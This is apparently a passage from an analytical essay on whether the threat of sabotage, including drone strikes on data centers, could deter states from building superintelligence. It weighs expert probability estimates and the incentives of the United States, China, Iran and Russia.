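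Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, so sabotaging it would be self-defense. Most people don't see AI development that way today, but norms can change. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also expect intelligence agencies and cyber commands to prepare for sabotage routinely, whatever their political leaders think of superintelligence.

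Agencies may well do that for cyberattacks, but a missile or drone strike on a nuclear power would need a decision by the country's top leaders. Delaney gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if only the United States built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a further 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage would restrain the United States. But his estimate covers every kind of sabotage, including cyberattacks, and he thinks the violent kinds are much less likely, so on his reasoning the chance that strikes on data centers would restrain the United States must be well below 25 percent.

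Even a credible threat of sabotage might not stop a determined developer. Rehman and colleagues point out that a country that gives up its project loses roughly as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The projects slowed down, but nothing the players tried, including physical strikes, stopped them. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

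Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a threat can be useful even if the developer carries on. The developer might choose less alarming methods, and it would have to divert money from research to protection. How much this would slow it down depends on the protection. A rich developer could easily afford nets and stronger walls, while moving underground could delay it by a year or more.

Rehman and colleagues' comparison also leaves out what a developer might get in return for stopping. Delaney expects that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably agree to limit its own as well. A developer that gave up its project would then gain some safety from the rival's AI, which it would not get by waiting to be attacked.

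### Would cheap drones give weaker states a threat of their own?

Most of the debate concerns the United States and China. But Iran, which has no leading AI industry and no nuclear weapons, has put Amazon data centers in two countries out of service and threatened others.

Great powers do not need cheap drones to make such threats. In the first example, the strike costs 5 and the expected harm from retaliation is 60, so free drones would reduce the total only from 65 to 60. Cheap drones matter more to weaker states because they give those states some chance of success, when previously they had almost none.

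Retaliation is also a greater danger for a weaker state in peacetime. If a strike had an 80 percent chance of provoking retaliation, the expected loss would be 165, more than the delay is worth even if the strike were certain to succeed. During a war, a state whose enemy is already bombing it as hard as it can has little additional retaliation to fear, so the expected loss falls to about 5, and even a 10 percent chance of success is enough to justify a strike. This may be why the known drone attacks on data centers in 2026 came from countries at war. In peacetime, a weak state's threat is most believable when it threatens, as Iran does, to strike if it is attacked first.

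Russia is far behind in AI but has a huge nuclear arsenal. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, since it can't hope to compete with them. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country in this position might prefer an outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If so, perfect protection could be dangerous, because it would force Russia to choose between war and submission.

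In theory, more potential saboteurs could make deterrence more stable. A developer that had reached an understanding with China would still have to consider everyone else who could sabotage its data centers, and countries without an AI industry would gain some influence over a technology that might decide their future.

Deterrence is more likely to become less stable as more states gain the ability to strike data centers. If two states each had an independent 2 percent chance of striking a data center in a given year, the chance of at least one strike would be about 4 percent. With ten such states, it would be about 18 percent. Each state might have its own red line, and some of these would have nothing to do with AI. Iran threatens to strike if the war resumes, so a developer in the Gulf can't reduce that risk by slowing down its research. An attack by one of these states could also be mistaken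 for the work of a great power and start a conflict between two countries that had both kept their promises.

Defenses against drones would weaken these threats much more than the threat from a great power with long-range missiles. The United States and China might even need such defenses before they could agree to leave their sites exposed to each other, since neither would want other attackers to be able to hit those sites too. When the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it cited a similar problem, saying the treaty prevented it from building defenses it needed against terrorists and hostile smaller states.
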